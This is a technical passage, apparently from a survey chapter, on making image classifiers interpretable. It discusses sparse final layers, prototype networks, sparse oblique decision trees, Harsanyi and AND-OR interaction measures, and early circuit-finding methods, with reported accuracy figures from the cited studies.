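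The rankings probably matter more. Bau and colleagues ranked filters by how much removing them harmed the class. A weight is a much cruder guide, since a feature with a large weight may be rarely active or, like unit 2 in the heron example, add nothing to the margin. Removing ten features chosen by a better ranking might therefore do more harm in the original ResNet-50. The counts by Geng and colleagues suggest this, since one feature was typically enough for a single picture.

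The two studies' removals also affected rival classes differently. When Bau and colleagues set a filter to zero, they removed it for all 365 scene classes. Wong and colleagues removed each class's top ten features for that class only, so its rivals could still use them. Finally, the ski resort figures are balanced accuracies for one class, so they can't be compared with accuracy over 1,000 classes.

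So the table shows that the largest weights of a dense layer are a poor summary of how the layer classifies images, and that features with smaller weights also carry plenty of usable evidence. The second point agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that a good new classifier for small photographs can be built from a random fifth of ResNet-50's final features. The table does not rule out that the original network relies on a few features.

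### Can people predict the sparse layer?

A short list of features is useful only if a person can learn something from it about the classifier's behaviour. Wong and colleagues tested this with paid annotators. They used the adversarially trained ResNet-50 because its features are easier to visualise. Its sparse layer used 39 features per class on average, rather than 20 to 30, and was 57.65% accurate.

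For each task, the experimenters chose a target class and showed an annotator five features that the layer used for it. Each feature appeared as a synthetic picture that strongly activates it, with its weight. The annotator, who did not know the class, then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. An answer counted as correct if the classifier gave that photograph the highest probability of belonging to the target class, regardless of what it showed.

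Annotators were right in 63.0% of tasks with features from the sparse layer and 35.6% with features from the original layer. Guessing would give 33.3%. The sparse layer kept its advantage when the highest-scoring photograph was from another class (57.3% against 30.6%), so annotators were not simply identifying the class and picking a picture of it.

The size of the gap is partly due to how many features each layer uses. The experimenters drew the five features at random from those whose weights were at least 5% of the largest weight for the class. Five is a sizeable share of the sparse layer's 39 features, but in the original layer, where all 2,048 features have some weight, five probably determine far less of the score. The study is good evidence that a small sample of the sparse layer represents it well. It is weaker evidence on whether the selected features are individually easier to understand,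 since both layers draw on the same 2,048.

The study's task was also easier than predicting a class, because the three photographs came from well-separated places in the classifier's ranking for the target class. One was in the top 0.01% of all test pictures, one between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one between the 90th and 95th. Annotators who could do this task reliably might still be unable to tell whether the network would classify a picture as a heron or a crane.

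### Using the short lists to find faults

Short lists also help explain errors. Suppose the sparse layer predicts class $p$ for a picture whose true class is $l$. Wong and colleagues score each feature by its contribution to the margin of $p$ over $l$, $(w_{pj} - w_{lj})\,z_j$, as in the heron example. Setting only the highest-scoring feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the errors on ImageNet, and 26% in the adversarially trained network.

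Annotators who saw such a picture without its labels said that the offending feature's pattern was visible in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for a random feature. In one case, a feature for red tips led to the wrong answer "maracas", and the obvious remedy would be to add training pictures of maracas without red tips.

A fault found this way may not be a fault of the original network. Annotators identified background patterns that the sparse layer associated with a class, such as water with "snorkel" and a chain-link fence with "ballplayer". When the researchers edited these patterns into photographs of other things, the sparse layer's answer consistently changed to the expected class, but the original layer's answer changed only in some cases. Debugging the original network therefore requires testing each suspected fault on it directly.

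### Few features per class, but many in all

A classifier that uses only twenty features per class can still be very large. With 1,000 classes, such a layer has 20,000 or more non-zero weights, and different classes use different features. A full explanation of why an image was classified as "heron" also has to cover the features of the competing classes.

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues measured this effect in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024). They extracted 3,000 directions, which they call concepts, from the activations of a ResNet-50 and used these instead of individual neurons. A sum of a few concepts approximates each picture's activations. They then used the elastic net to fit a sparse linear layer on the concepts. Each class depended on few concepts, yet on an average picture 2,999.5 of the 3,000 had some influence on the logits.

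To reduce this number, they added a gate that subtracts a learned threshold from each concept's score and sets negative results to zero. A further penalty during training encourages most results to be zero. With the gate, an average of 21 concepts were active per picture, and accuracy was 79.03%, compared with 79.60% without the gate and 80.9% for the original network. This makes the explanation of a single picture short, but not necessarily the explanation of a whole class.

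Another way to shorten the account is to restrict the total number of features from the start.

### Retraining the features to fit a sparse layer

In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) aimed for an average of five features per class, citing an old finding in psychology that people can keep about seven things in mind. They start with an ordinary trained network. If they want only 50 features in all, they add them one at a time by lowering the elastic net penalty until the fit first uses a new feature. They then compute a regularisation path over the selected features and pick a layer with at most five per class on average.

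Unlike Wong and colleagues, they then fix the sparse layer and continue to train the rest of the network, so that the features change to suit the few connections that remain. Comparing accuracy before and after this step shows how much of the sparsity was already available in the original features and how much the extra training created. On ImageNet, their original ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.1%.

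| Features available | Features per class (average) | Accuracy with frozen features | Accuracy after retraining the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | at most 5 | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| 50 | at most 5 | 44.8% | 72.8% |

With frozen features, a limit of five per class lowers accuracy by about 14 points. (Another comparison in the same paper gives an even lower accuracy, 58.0%, for Wong and colleagues' method under this limit.) Wong and colleagues lost only about two points with 20 to 30 features per class. Five per class are enough to match the original network on ImageNet, but only after the network is retrained to work with so few.

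The difference was smaller on narrower tasks. For 200 species of birds, a limit of five features per class lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.0% with frozen features, and retraining brought it back to 86.5%. For car models the figures were 93.6%, 92.1% and 93.3%. These results are not fully comparable with those for ImageNet, because on the smaller datasets Norrenbrock and colleagues had trained the original network with an additional loss that prepares it for sparsity. This loss is lower when the features that matter for a picture respond to different places in it, so that the five features do not all detect the same thing. Without the additional loss, the sparse layer for birds reached 81.8% accuracy before retraining.

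Retraining can also reduce accuracy. With DenseNet121, a different architecture, on a dataset of 555 kinds of North American birds, it lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 64.6% when all features were available, but raised it from 71.0% to 80.5% with only 50 features. Norrenbrock and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining helps when classes have to share features.

When classes share features, a single feature can't identify a class. If 1,000 classes each use five of only 50 features, each feature serves an average of 100 classes. The classifier therefore distinguishes herons, for example, by their combination of five features.

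Later versions simplify the connections further. In *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), a feature counts for a class, counts against it or has no bearing on it, so a reader no longer has to compare weights of many different sizes. *QPM* (2025) replaces the elastic net with discrete optimisation. Instead of shrinking weights until enough of them reach zero, it chooses which features to keep and assigns five to every class. This controls the count directly, whereas an average of five allows some classes to use many more. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the procedure to the features of a visual foundation model, a large network already trained for general use. In all of these methods, a final round of training adapts the features to the connections.

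### Training sparse parts from the beginning

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, shapes the features even earlier. The network turns each picture into a grid of patches and assigns every patch, as nearly as possible, to a single prototype, a recurring visual part such as a dog's ear. For each prototype, it keeps the highest score any patch receives. These presence scores range from 0 to 1, and most are close to 0 or 1.

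The network learns its prototypes before it is given any class labels. The researchers show it two altered versions of the same picture and train it to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. A second loss term ensures that every prototype appears in each batch of pictures, since otherwise the network could meet the first requirement by assigning every patch to one prototype. The researchers then add the class labels and train the features and the final layer together.

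The final layer works as a scoring sheet. Its weights cannot be negative, and more than 99% of them are zero. To score a class, the layer multiplies the presence score of each prototype found in the image by its weight for that class, then adds the results. A prototype therefore cannot lower a class's score, but it can still make that class lose by raising a rival's score. If the image contains no prototypes that count towards any class, all the scores stay near zero and the network can abstain. A standard classifier converts its logits into probabilities that add up to 100%, so it always favours some class.

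Nauta and colleagues train the features together with the sparse layer, and contrast this with the method of Wong and colleagues, who keep the features frozen. With joint training, the short explanation describes the network people will use, but it does not explain networks that already exist. A hospital could replace its conventional diagnostic classifier with such a network, but could not use the new network's scoring sheet to explain the old one's past decisions.

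Using fewer units can also make them less clear. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must separate pictures with a sun or a dog from pictures with neither. A person would want one unit for suns and another for dogs. A network trained to use few units can classify the pictures with a single unit that responds to both. The class description is then as short as possible, but its only unit is polysemantic. To prevent this, Nauta and colleagues train their prototypes on visual similarity before introducing the labels.

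### Trees that test weighted sums

All the replacements so far are linear layers, which compute a score for every class and compare the scores. A decision tree instead applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Each path through the tree is already an if-then rule.

A conventional tree compares one feature with one threshold at each step, and this works badly when classes differ by a balance of several features. In the two-class heron network, the answer is "heron" when

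$$0.5\,z_1 - 0.8\,z_3 - 0.2\,z_4 \ge 0$$

If the tree can test this weighted sum, one test is enough. A tree that can test only one unit at a time has to approximate the boundary with a staircase. It might test whether unit 1 exceeds 2, then whether unit 3 is below 1, then whether unit 1 exceeds 3, adding more steps for a closer approximation.

*Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2021) keeps a network's convolutional layers and replaces the remaining layers with a decision tree trained on the convolutional output. Each split in the tree tests a weighted sum of its inputs, and a penalty during training keeps most of the weights at zero. The tree is called "oblique" because these splits can form slanted boundaries.

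Networks are usually trained by gradually adjusting all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. This does not work for trees, because a small change in a weight usually sends every picture down the same path, so the error stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction. Hada and colleagues instead use an algorithm called Tree Alternating Optimization, which starts with a tree of fixed shape and random weights and improves one question at a time while keeping the others fixed.

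To fit a single question in the middle of the tree, the algorithm collects the training pictures that currently reach it and tries sending each one both ways. If a picture of a sneaker would end up at the answer "bag" on the left and "sneaker" on the right, the algorithm labels it "right". If both directions lead to equally good answers, the choice makes no difference for that picture. The algorithm then separates the "left" pictures from the "right" ones with a sparse weighted sum, using the same kind of fit as before, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. At a leaf, the best answer is the most common class among the pictures that arrive there.

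Two questions at the same depth never receive the same picture, so the algorithm can improve them independently. It works from the deepest level up to the root and then starts again. Hada and colleagues ran 40 rounds. If the penalty drives all the weights in a question to zero, every picture that reaches it takes the same branch, and the algorithm can delete the question.

They applied this to a VGG-16 that distinguishes 16 ImageNet classes with a test error of 6.79%. A tree with 39 nodes, counting questions and leaves, had an error of 7.90% and used 1,366 of the 8,192 activations in the last convolutional layer. A sparser tree with exactly one leaf per class used 408 activations and had an error of 9.56%. Each activation is the value at one position in a filter's map, so these activation counts are not comparable with counts of whole filters.

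### From sneakers and bags to a whole class

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán give more detail on a smaller problem in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*. They trained LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. The network's last convolutional layer produces 400 activations, from 16 filters at 25 positions each, and the layers after it contain 59,134 weights and constants.

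Their best tree replaces those layers with 11 splits, 12 leaves and 1,298 non-zero parameters. Its test error is 11.7%, about one point worse than the network's. The best trees that test one activation at a time were far larger and much less accurate. One had 4,400 nodes and 21.8% error, and another, trained with a standard older algorithm, had 5,567 nodes and 23.4% error. This suggests that rules over single thresholded units may describe a classifier poorly.

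Some of the questions are very sparse. The tree uses 32 of the 400 activations to separate sneakers from bags. The other questions use more, with 122 at the root to separate shoes and bags from most clothes, and 193 to separate coats from shirts, which look similar.

The 32 activations are not enough to recognise a sneaker, however. Only 6,439 of the 60,000 training pictures reach that question, and 359 of them are bags. Earlier questions filter out the other bags, along with the clothes, ankle boots and sandals. A sneaker passes four questions on the way to its leaf, with 122, 143, 148 and 32 non-zero weights. These 445 weights apply to between 148 and 400 different activations, so a rule for "sneaker" that included all four sums would be long and could involve every activation in the layer.

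The number of weights at each question also depends on how the researchers set the penalty. In the original algorithm, the penalty has the same strength at every question, but the error is summed over all the pictures that reach the question. The root receives all 60,000, so the error outweighs the penalty there and the root keeps many weights. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán multiply the penalty by $n^{\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of pictures that reach the question and they choose $\alpha$ (unrelated to the one in the elastic net). With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty grows in proportion to the number of pictures, so the balance between error and penalty is the same throughout the tree.

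The root of their best tree used $\alpha = 1$ and had 122 weights. Two other trees with different settings had roots with 253 and 341 weights and test errors of 12.4% and 13.0%. Across a range of settings with broadly similar errors, the total number of non-zero weights ranged from about 220 to about 5,000. These counts show that a compact classifier exists for these features, but not how many activations the network itself uses to separate shoes from clothes, because the network has no step that makes this split.

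Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán call a tree and the layers it replaces "approximately functionally equivalent" if they make the same or nearly the same predictions on training and test images. Similar error rates are weak evidence of this equivalence. A better test is to use the tree to predict something about the network, then check that prediction on the network.

### Putting the tree's findings back into the network

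Hada and colleagues do this with masks, which change selected activations before they enter the network's own final layers. Suppose that no activation is negative, as after a ReLU, and that the constant in one of the tree's questions is roughly zero, as in the trees they trained. If a mask sets every activation with a negative weight in that question to zero, the weighted sum cannot be negative, and every picture goes to the right. Setting the activations with positive weights to zero instead sends every picture to the left.

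In the heron network, this would mean setting units 3 and 4 to zero to obtain "heron", or unit 1 to obtain "goose". The mask is bound to work there because the weighted sum is exactly the network's own margin. If a tree only imitates a network, the mask is certain to work only in the tree. If it also works when the activations pass through the network's original layers, this is evidence that those layers respond to the same activations in the same direction.

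Hada and colleagues combined masks for several questions to try to make the VGG-16 assign every picture to one chosen class, never choose a particular class, or mistake one class for its neighbour in the tree. A mask typically changed between 10 and 40 activations. They report that the masked network behaved like the masked tree most of the time.

The masks that stop the network from choosing a class come closest to a test of necessity. They remove the activations that favour the class over its neighbour, the class that shares its last question in the tree and is usually similar to it. If the network then stops choosing the class, it needed those activations to distinguish the class from its neighbour, though perhaps not from the other 14. The masks that force every picture into one class are harder to interpret. Besides setting activations to zero, Hada and colleagues add small positive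 values to some of those that favour the desired class. They point out that, in the tree, these values would be enough to select that class without any information from the picture. A network that outputs "goose" under such a mask may therefore be responding to the added values rather than to the picture.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán came closer to testing whether a few activations are sufficient for the network's decisions. They set all activations to zero except those with non-zero weights at one question, then passed the result through LeNet-5's original final layers. The network could then recognise only certain classes. They conclude that a small fraction of the activations drives the network's decisions.

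This claim is too strong because, as in the ski resort experiment, the remaining classes may win only for lack of competition. Keeping an equal number of random activations instead would show how much of the effect is due to that. The masks show that the network's own layers can use the selected activations for these classes, but not whether those layers combine the activations by anything like the tree's weighted sums when all 400 are present.

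## Do the units act separately or in combination?

A list of important units is easiest to read if each unit contributes separately, because a reader can then consider them one by one. If two units matter only together, or if either can replace the other, separate scores are misleading, and a correct description has to join the units with "and" or "or". Whether units can combine in these ways depends on where they are in the network.

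### Where combinations can arise

Units that feed a linear final layer cannot interact in a logit, because each adds its own term regardless of the other units' activations, as in the heron table. They also cannot interact in the margin between two given classes, because the difference between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The units can still interact in the decision, which compares all the classes at once. The heron example shows this when "crane" is a third class and units 3 and 4 are set to zero.

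| Units working | Heron | Goose | Crane | Heron's margin over its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 6.6 | −0.6 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.6 | +1.4 |

Unit 2 alone does not change the margin between "heron" and its strongest rival, but it improves the margin by 2 when unit 1 is also working, because the strongest rival is then "crane". "Heron" wins outright only if both units are working. This "and" condition arises from the comparison between classes and is not present in the logits themselves.

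In earlier layers, units can also interact in the logits. Suppose units A and B each have an activation of 1 and feed a later unit, which adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. This later unit is active only if A and B are both working. If the class logit is

$$z_A + z_B + 3\max(0,\; z_A + z_B - 1)$$

then it is 1 with either unit alone and 5 with both.

### Measuring a joint effect

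The Harsanyi interaction, a formula that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1963, measures how much a group contributes beyond what its smaller subgroups already account for. Let $v(T)$ be the network's output when only the members of set $T$ are present. The interaction of a set $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of members. For a pair, this means taking the output with both present, subtracting the output with each one alone, and adding back the output with neither.

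| | Neither | A | B | Both | Interaction of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units that work together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 |
| Units that replace each other | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 |

The interactions of all the subsets sum exactly to the output. In the first case, A contributes 1, B contributes 1 and the pair contributes 3, for a total of 5. In the second, the sum is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4.

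The second sum is correct, but it is simpler to say that the output is 4 if A or B is present. An OR interaction expresses this as a single term that counts in full when at least one of its units is present. With three interchangeable units, the OR version still needs only one term, while the AND version needs seven: +4 for each unit, −4 for each pair and +4 for all three.

Removing units one at a time hides the importance of units that can substitute for each other, as the duplicate units showed. But when A and B work together, this method exaggerates their combined importance. Removing either one causes a loss of 4, so the separate losses add up to 8, but removing both causes a loss of only 5.

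Interactions also distinguish units that can substitute for each other from units that are useful only together. Shapley values can be the same in both cases because they divide each interaction equally among the units involved. If the output is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the interaction is −1 for two exact substitutes and +1 for two units that work only as a pair.

### Interactions between regions of a picture

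Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has published more than 20 papers on these interactions. The variables are usually regions of a picture rather than hidden units. To find $v(T)$, the researchers leave the regions in $T$ unchanged, replace the others with a fixed baseline value and run the network. Ten regions give 1,024 masked versions of a picture and as many possible AND interactions. The group's central claim is that only a few of these interactions have a noticeable effect, and that those few reproduce the network's output on all the masked versions.

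Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, tested this on tables of data, three-dimensional shapes and pictures. The image networks recognised the digit 3, eyeglasses on faces, or birds against their backgrounds. They counted an interaction as salient if its effect was more than 5% of the strongest effect for the same input, and found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input.

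Many of the same interactions recurred across inputs and across networks. For inputs of one class, a list of 30 to 100 common interactions usually contained more than 60% to 80% of those salient for a single input. A salient interaction usually pushed the score in the same direction across inputs. When two networks were trained for the same task, 50% to 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, and the share was highest for the strongest interactions.

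For comparison, interactions drawn at random from all possible sets overlapped by less than 5%. This control is rather weak because interactions of one or two regions may be salient in almost any network, and a random draw contains few of them. Random interactions with the same numbers of regions would have been a stricter comparison.

In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) shorten the description by splitting the output of a deep neural network (DNN) into two parts and explaining one with AND terms and the other with OR terms. They search for the split that minimises the sum of the terms' absolute sizes. The terms must still reproduce the output on every masked version of the input, either exactly or within a small permitted error.

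Other tests in the programme used more varied pictures. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, computed interactions in networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and found that 80% to 95% of the interactions were almost zero. Interactions among many regions generalised less well from training to test inputs than interactions among few. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) studies VGG-16 and three ResNets, with one ImageNet picture from each of the 1,000 classes. It uses ten variables per picture and tries to reproduce the network's output with the 100 strongest interactions.

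These descriptions use a small fraction of the possible terms, but twenty to eighty terms for one picture is still far more than a person would put in an if-then rule. Each term also has its own numerical effect, so the descriptions are closer to a weighted sum of small conditions than to a single rule.

### Why most interactions might be close to zero

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on the number of salient interactions under three conditions. Let $n$ be the number of variables, and let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the average output over all masked versions of the input with exactly $m$ variables visible, minus the output when every variable is masked.

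- No interaction involves more than $M$ variables, where $M$ is smaller than $n$. An AND over 100 regions would vanish if any one of them were covered, and Ren and colleagues argue that networks rarely learn anything so fragile.
- The average output $\bar u^{(m)}$ never falls as more variables become visible.
- The average output does not collapse when variables are masked. For any $m' \le m$ and some positive constant $p$,

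$$\bar u^{(m')} \ge \left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^{p} \bar u^{(m)}$$

A picture with half its regions visible must keep, on average, at least half of the effect when $p = 1$ and at least 35% when $p = 1.5$.

When $m' = 1$ and $m = n$, the third condition means that the effect of the whole picture can be at most $n^p$ times the average effect of a single region. The average outputs depend only on the total effect of all single variables, the total effect of all pairs, and so on for larger groups, so limiting the averages also limits these totals. If the interactions of $k$ variables mostly have the same sign, only a few of them can be large when their total is limited.

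Large positive and negative interactions could, however, cancel out and leave a small total. The theorem allows for this with $\eta^{(k)}$, the sum of the effects of all interactions of $k$ variables divided by the sum of their absolute values. The number of salient interactions of $k$ variables is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{n^{\,p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|}$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold for counting as salient and $\delta$ is a correction to the exponent. The limit becomes very loose if the effects nearly cancel.

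Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on three language models, with ten words from each sentence as variables. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition, and $p$ was about 0.9 to 1.5. The models had 29 to 51 salient interactions on average, while the theorem's limit averaged 184 to 293. Ten words have 1,024 possible interactions, so the limit is 18% to 29% of the total. The measured counts are therefore much stronger evidence of sparsity than the theorem.

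Image classifiers may not meet the third condition. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, cite an experiment in which ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, the level of guessing, when half of each picture was randomly removed. A small transformer, DeiT-S, still scored 70%. ResNet-50's drop suggests that $p$ could be large for some convolutional networks, although the theorem uses a different output from accuracy. If $p$ is large, the theorem guarantees little.

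Ren and colleagues also describe functions whose interactions are not sparse. If a network recognises sky when any of many patches is blue, describing that rule with only AND terms takes a very large number of them. Whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones is even harder to describe this way, because every digit matters in combination with all the others.

### Does an exact decomposition show what a network encodes?

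The exact reconstruction is not evidence by itself, because $n$ variables give $2^n$ masked outputs and $2^n$ interactions, so the formula can reproduce any set of outputs, even random numbers. Li and Zhang raise this objection themselves and reply that they would not expect a mere mathematical transformation to produce a small set of interactions that recur across inputs and networks.

They support this reply with networks trained on corrupted data. When they gave some training examples random labels, or added noise to the inputs, the interactions recurred less often and their effects were less consistent in direction, although the decomposition was still exact. In another test, they coloured all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red, so that colour alone gave the answer. Networks trained on these pictures relied much less on interactions between several regions. These results are good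 evidence that the measure responds to what a network has learned, but they concern only how a network's output changes with its input.

Whether variables interact can depend on the value used to mask them. In the example where A and B together raise the logit from 0 to 5, "absent" meant an activation of 0, and the interaction was 3. If we instead replace a missing unit with an average activation of 0.5, the logit is 1 with neither unit, 3 with either one alone and 5 with both, so the interaction is 5 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 0. Li and Zhang used zero for handwritten digits and average values for faces and birds. Ren and colleagues cite work in the same programme that chooses baseline values by how sparse they make the interactions. This method is principled, but sparsity found with such a baseline is no longer independent evidence, because the baseline was chosen to produce it.

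The split between AND and OR terms is another choice. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the search for the sparsest split twice on the same language model and sentences, from different starting points. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions appeared in both runs. They therefore propose analysing several networks for the same task together and favouring interactions that all the networks share. This increased the overlap between the interactions found in a ResNet-20 and a VGG-16 that recognised the digit 3. Some of that increase comes from the method itself, because it selects the split partly for agreement between the networks.

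Each extra variable doubles the number of masked versions, which limits how many variables can be used in practice. In the digit experiment, the researchers used a few patches that people had marked as important, so the result depends partly on that selection. Interactions among more variables are also less reliable. Chen and colleagues show that if every output has a small random error, the variance of an interaction's error doubles with each variable it includes. For ten variables, it is 1,024 times the variance of the error in a single output.

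Finally, some measured interactions may come from the last comparison between classes. For networks with several classes, the programme often uses the log-odds of the correct class $c$ as the output. If $p_c$ is its probability, then

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = F_c - \log\sum_{k \ne c} e^{F_k}$$

With two classes, this is the margin. With more than two, the last term is not a weighted sum, so it can produce interactions even when the logits contain none, as in the crane example. Chen and colleagues avoided this in their digit experiment by using the logit itself.

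### Disjunctive and compositional networks

Jiang and colleagues studied combinations of patches without computing every interaction. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into 49 patches and blurred the ones they wanted to remove. They then searched for minimal sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the network's confidence in its answer. They deleted patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller sets, or sub-explanations, that preserved at least 50% of that confidence.

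Researchers distinguish two kinds of behaviour. A disjunctive network can recognise a picture from any of several small sets of patches, but its confidence drops quickly if a patch is missing from the set. This resembles an OR over several ANDs. In a compositional network, confidence falls gradually as patches disappear. Despite the name, this is closer to a weighted sum of separate contributions than to an AND.

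| Network | Minimal sets per picture | Patches per set | Sub-explanations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| ConvNeXt-T, smaller filters | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3,090 |
| ConvNeXt-T, smaller filters and batch normalisation | 9.3 | 6.5 | 673 |

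Traditional convolutional networks were more disjunctive and ordinary transformers more compositional. Set size could explain part of the difference, since a larger set has more subsets to count, but ConvNeXt-T has smaller sets than ResNet-50 and 18 times as many sub-explanations. Attention cannot be the whole explanation either, because ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with some design features borrowed from transformers.

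In the last two rows, replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation left the minimal sets almost unchanged but cut the number of sub-explanations by 78%. Layer normalisation rescales a network's channels together, whereas batch normalisation rescales each one separately. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation therefore lets a few large activations dominate the prediction. When they compared the channels in ConvNeXt's last block, the strongest ones stood out much more with batch normalisation.

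This fits the counts by Geng and colleagues. One final feature was typically enough for a picture in ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, while three networks with layer normalisation needed three to seven. Those networks differ in many other ways, so the match is only suggestive. It does not necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that batch normalisation spreads class information across units, which concerned whole classes and came from a comparison with a network without batch normalisation. A few channels can dominate on each picture even if different channels do so on different pictures.

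If the same pattern holds for units, short rules with several alternatives would describe a network with batch normalisation better than one with layer normalisation, where a weighted sum might be more faithful.

### When the variables are hidden units

Interactions between image regions reveal little about interactions between units. A single unit may respond only when a long neck and a pointed beak are both visible. The two regions then interact strongly, even if the final layer just adds up the units' contributions. Ren and colleagues attribute sparse interactions to the task, not to sparse weights or features inside the network. Two networks that compute the same function have identical interactions between regions, however differently they distribute the computation across their units.

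Studies of the inside of image classifiers have mostly kept image regions as the variables. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) extends the interaction measure to intermediate layers. It reports that early and middle layers carry many redundant interactions between input variables, and that later layers remove them. *H-Sets* (2026) also measures interactions in image classifiers, but between sets of pixels.

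The formula works just as well for units if the experimenter ablates the absent ones and leaves the rest of the network intact. Using units makes pictures easier to compare, because unit 37 is the same unit in every picture, while a region in the same place may show a beak in one picture and water in another. But it makes networks harder to compare, because unit 37 in one network has no natural counterpart in another.

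An interaction between units in different layers is also ambiguous. If unit A supplies all of unit B's input and affects the logit only through B, ablating either unit removes the effect. The formula then gives a strong AND, although the units are successive steps in one computation rather than two pieces of evidence.

The number of units is a greater obstacle. Computing all the interactions between the 20 filters that matter most for ski resorts would take about a million runs per picture, although computing only those between pairs would take 211.

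Figures from Bau and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the interaction between those 20 filters as one group and the other 492 as another. With the whole layer off, every picture gets the same answer and balanced accuracy is 50%. It rises by 27.7 points with only the 20 filters on, by 3.5 with only the other 492 on, and by 31.4 with all of them on. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by only 0.2 points, so on this measure the two groups contribute almost separately. The filters within each group may still interact strongly, and an average over many pictures can hide combinations that matter for some of them.

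*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) presents a network whose hidden units are themselves interactions. Each unit computes an AND over a particular set of image regions, becoming zero if any of them is masked. The network ensures this by setting a unit to zero whenever any of the earlier units that feed it is zero. Every output is a weighted sum of all the units, so the exact Shapley value of each region can be calculated in a single run. The design makes clear what each unit combines, but it does not explain how units combine in an ordinary classifier.

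Researchers have directly measured interactions between internal components in language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied attention heads in GPT-2 on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Removing eleven heads individually lowered the model's margin for the correct name by a total of 0.67, while removing them together lowered it by 1.30, because some of the heads take over when others are missing. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was close to the sum of the separate effects.

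Redundancy can differ greatly between groups of neurons in the same study. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested all 64 combinations of six neurons that help a model handle "an" before a vowel. Removing any one of them barely changed the model's predictions, with a divergence of 0.06 to 0.07, where 0 means no change. Removing a particular pair raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20. In another group, which is involved in copying text from the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

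## Can the small set be traced through the whole network?

The 20 filters that a VGG-16 needs to recognise ski resorts are all in its last convolutional layer, and each depends on the twelve layers before it. If these 20 use most of the filters in those earlier layers, they are only the last step of a large computation. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour from the picture to the class score.

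### Circuits of units and circuits of connections

A circuit can be a list of units (filters or neurons) in each layer, or a list of connections through which one component affects another. Ablating a unit removes its signal everywhere, while cutting a connection changes the input to only one component.

Suppose an early filter detects diagonal edges and feeds two later filters, one for beaks and one for roofs. If the circuit for "heron" is a list of units, it must include the edge filter but doesn't show where that filter's signal goes. If the circuit is a set of connections, it can keep the route to the beak filter and drop the route to the roof filter. This is especially useful for polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things and may serve different classes through different connections.

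Counts of units and counts of connections are not comparable. Two fully connected layers with 100 units each have 200 units in total but 10,000 connections between them, so a circuit with only a tenth of the connections could still involve every unit.

### Early searches for paths

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, searched for the path that a single picture takes through a network. In AlexNet, Wang and colleagues attached a gate to each output channel of the five convolutional layers. A gate is a number $\lambda_i \ge 0$ that multiplies the channel's activation. With the network's weights frozen, they adjusted the gates to minimise

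$$\mathcal{L}\big(\text{original output},\ \text{gated output}\big) + \gamma \sum_i |\lambda_i|$$

The first term keeps the prediction the same, and the second pushes gates to zero. The channels whose gates stay open form the path. In VGG-16, this method could close about 87% of the gates without changing the prediction, and pictures of different classes had different paths.

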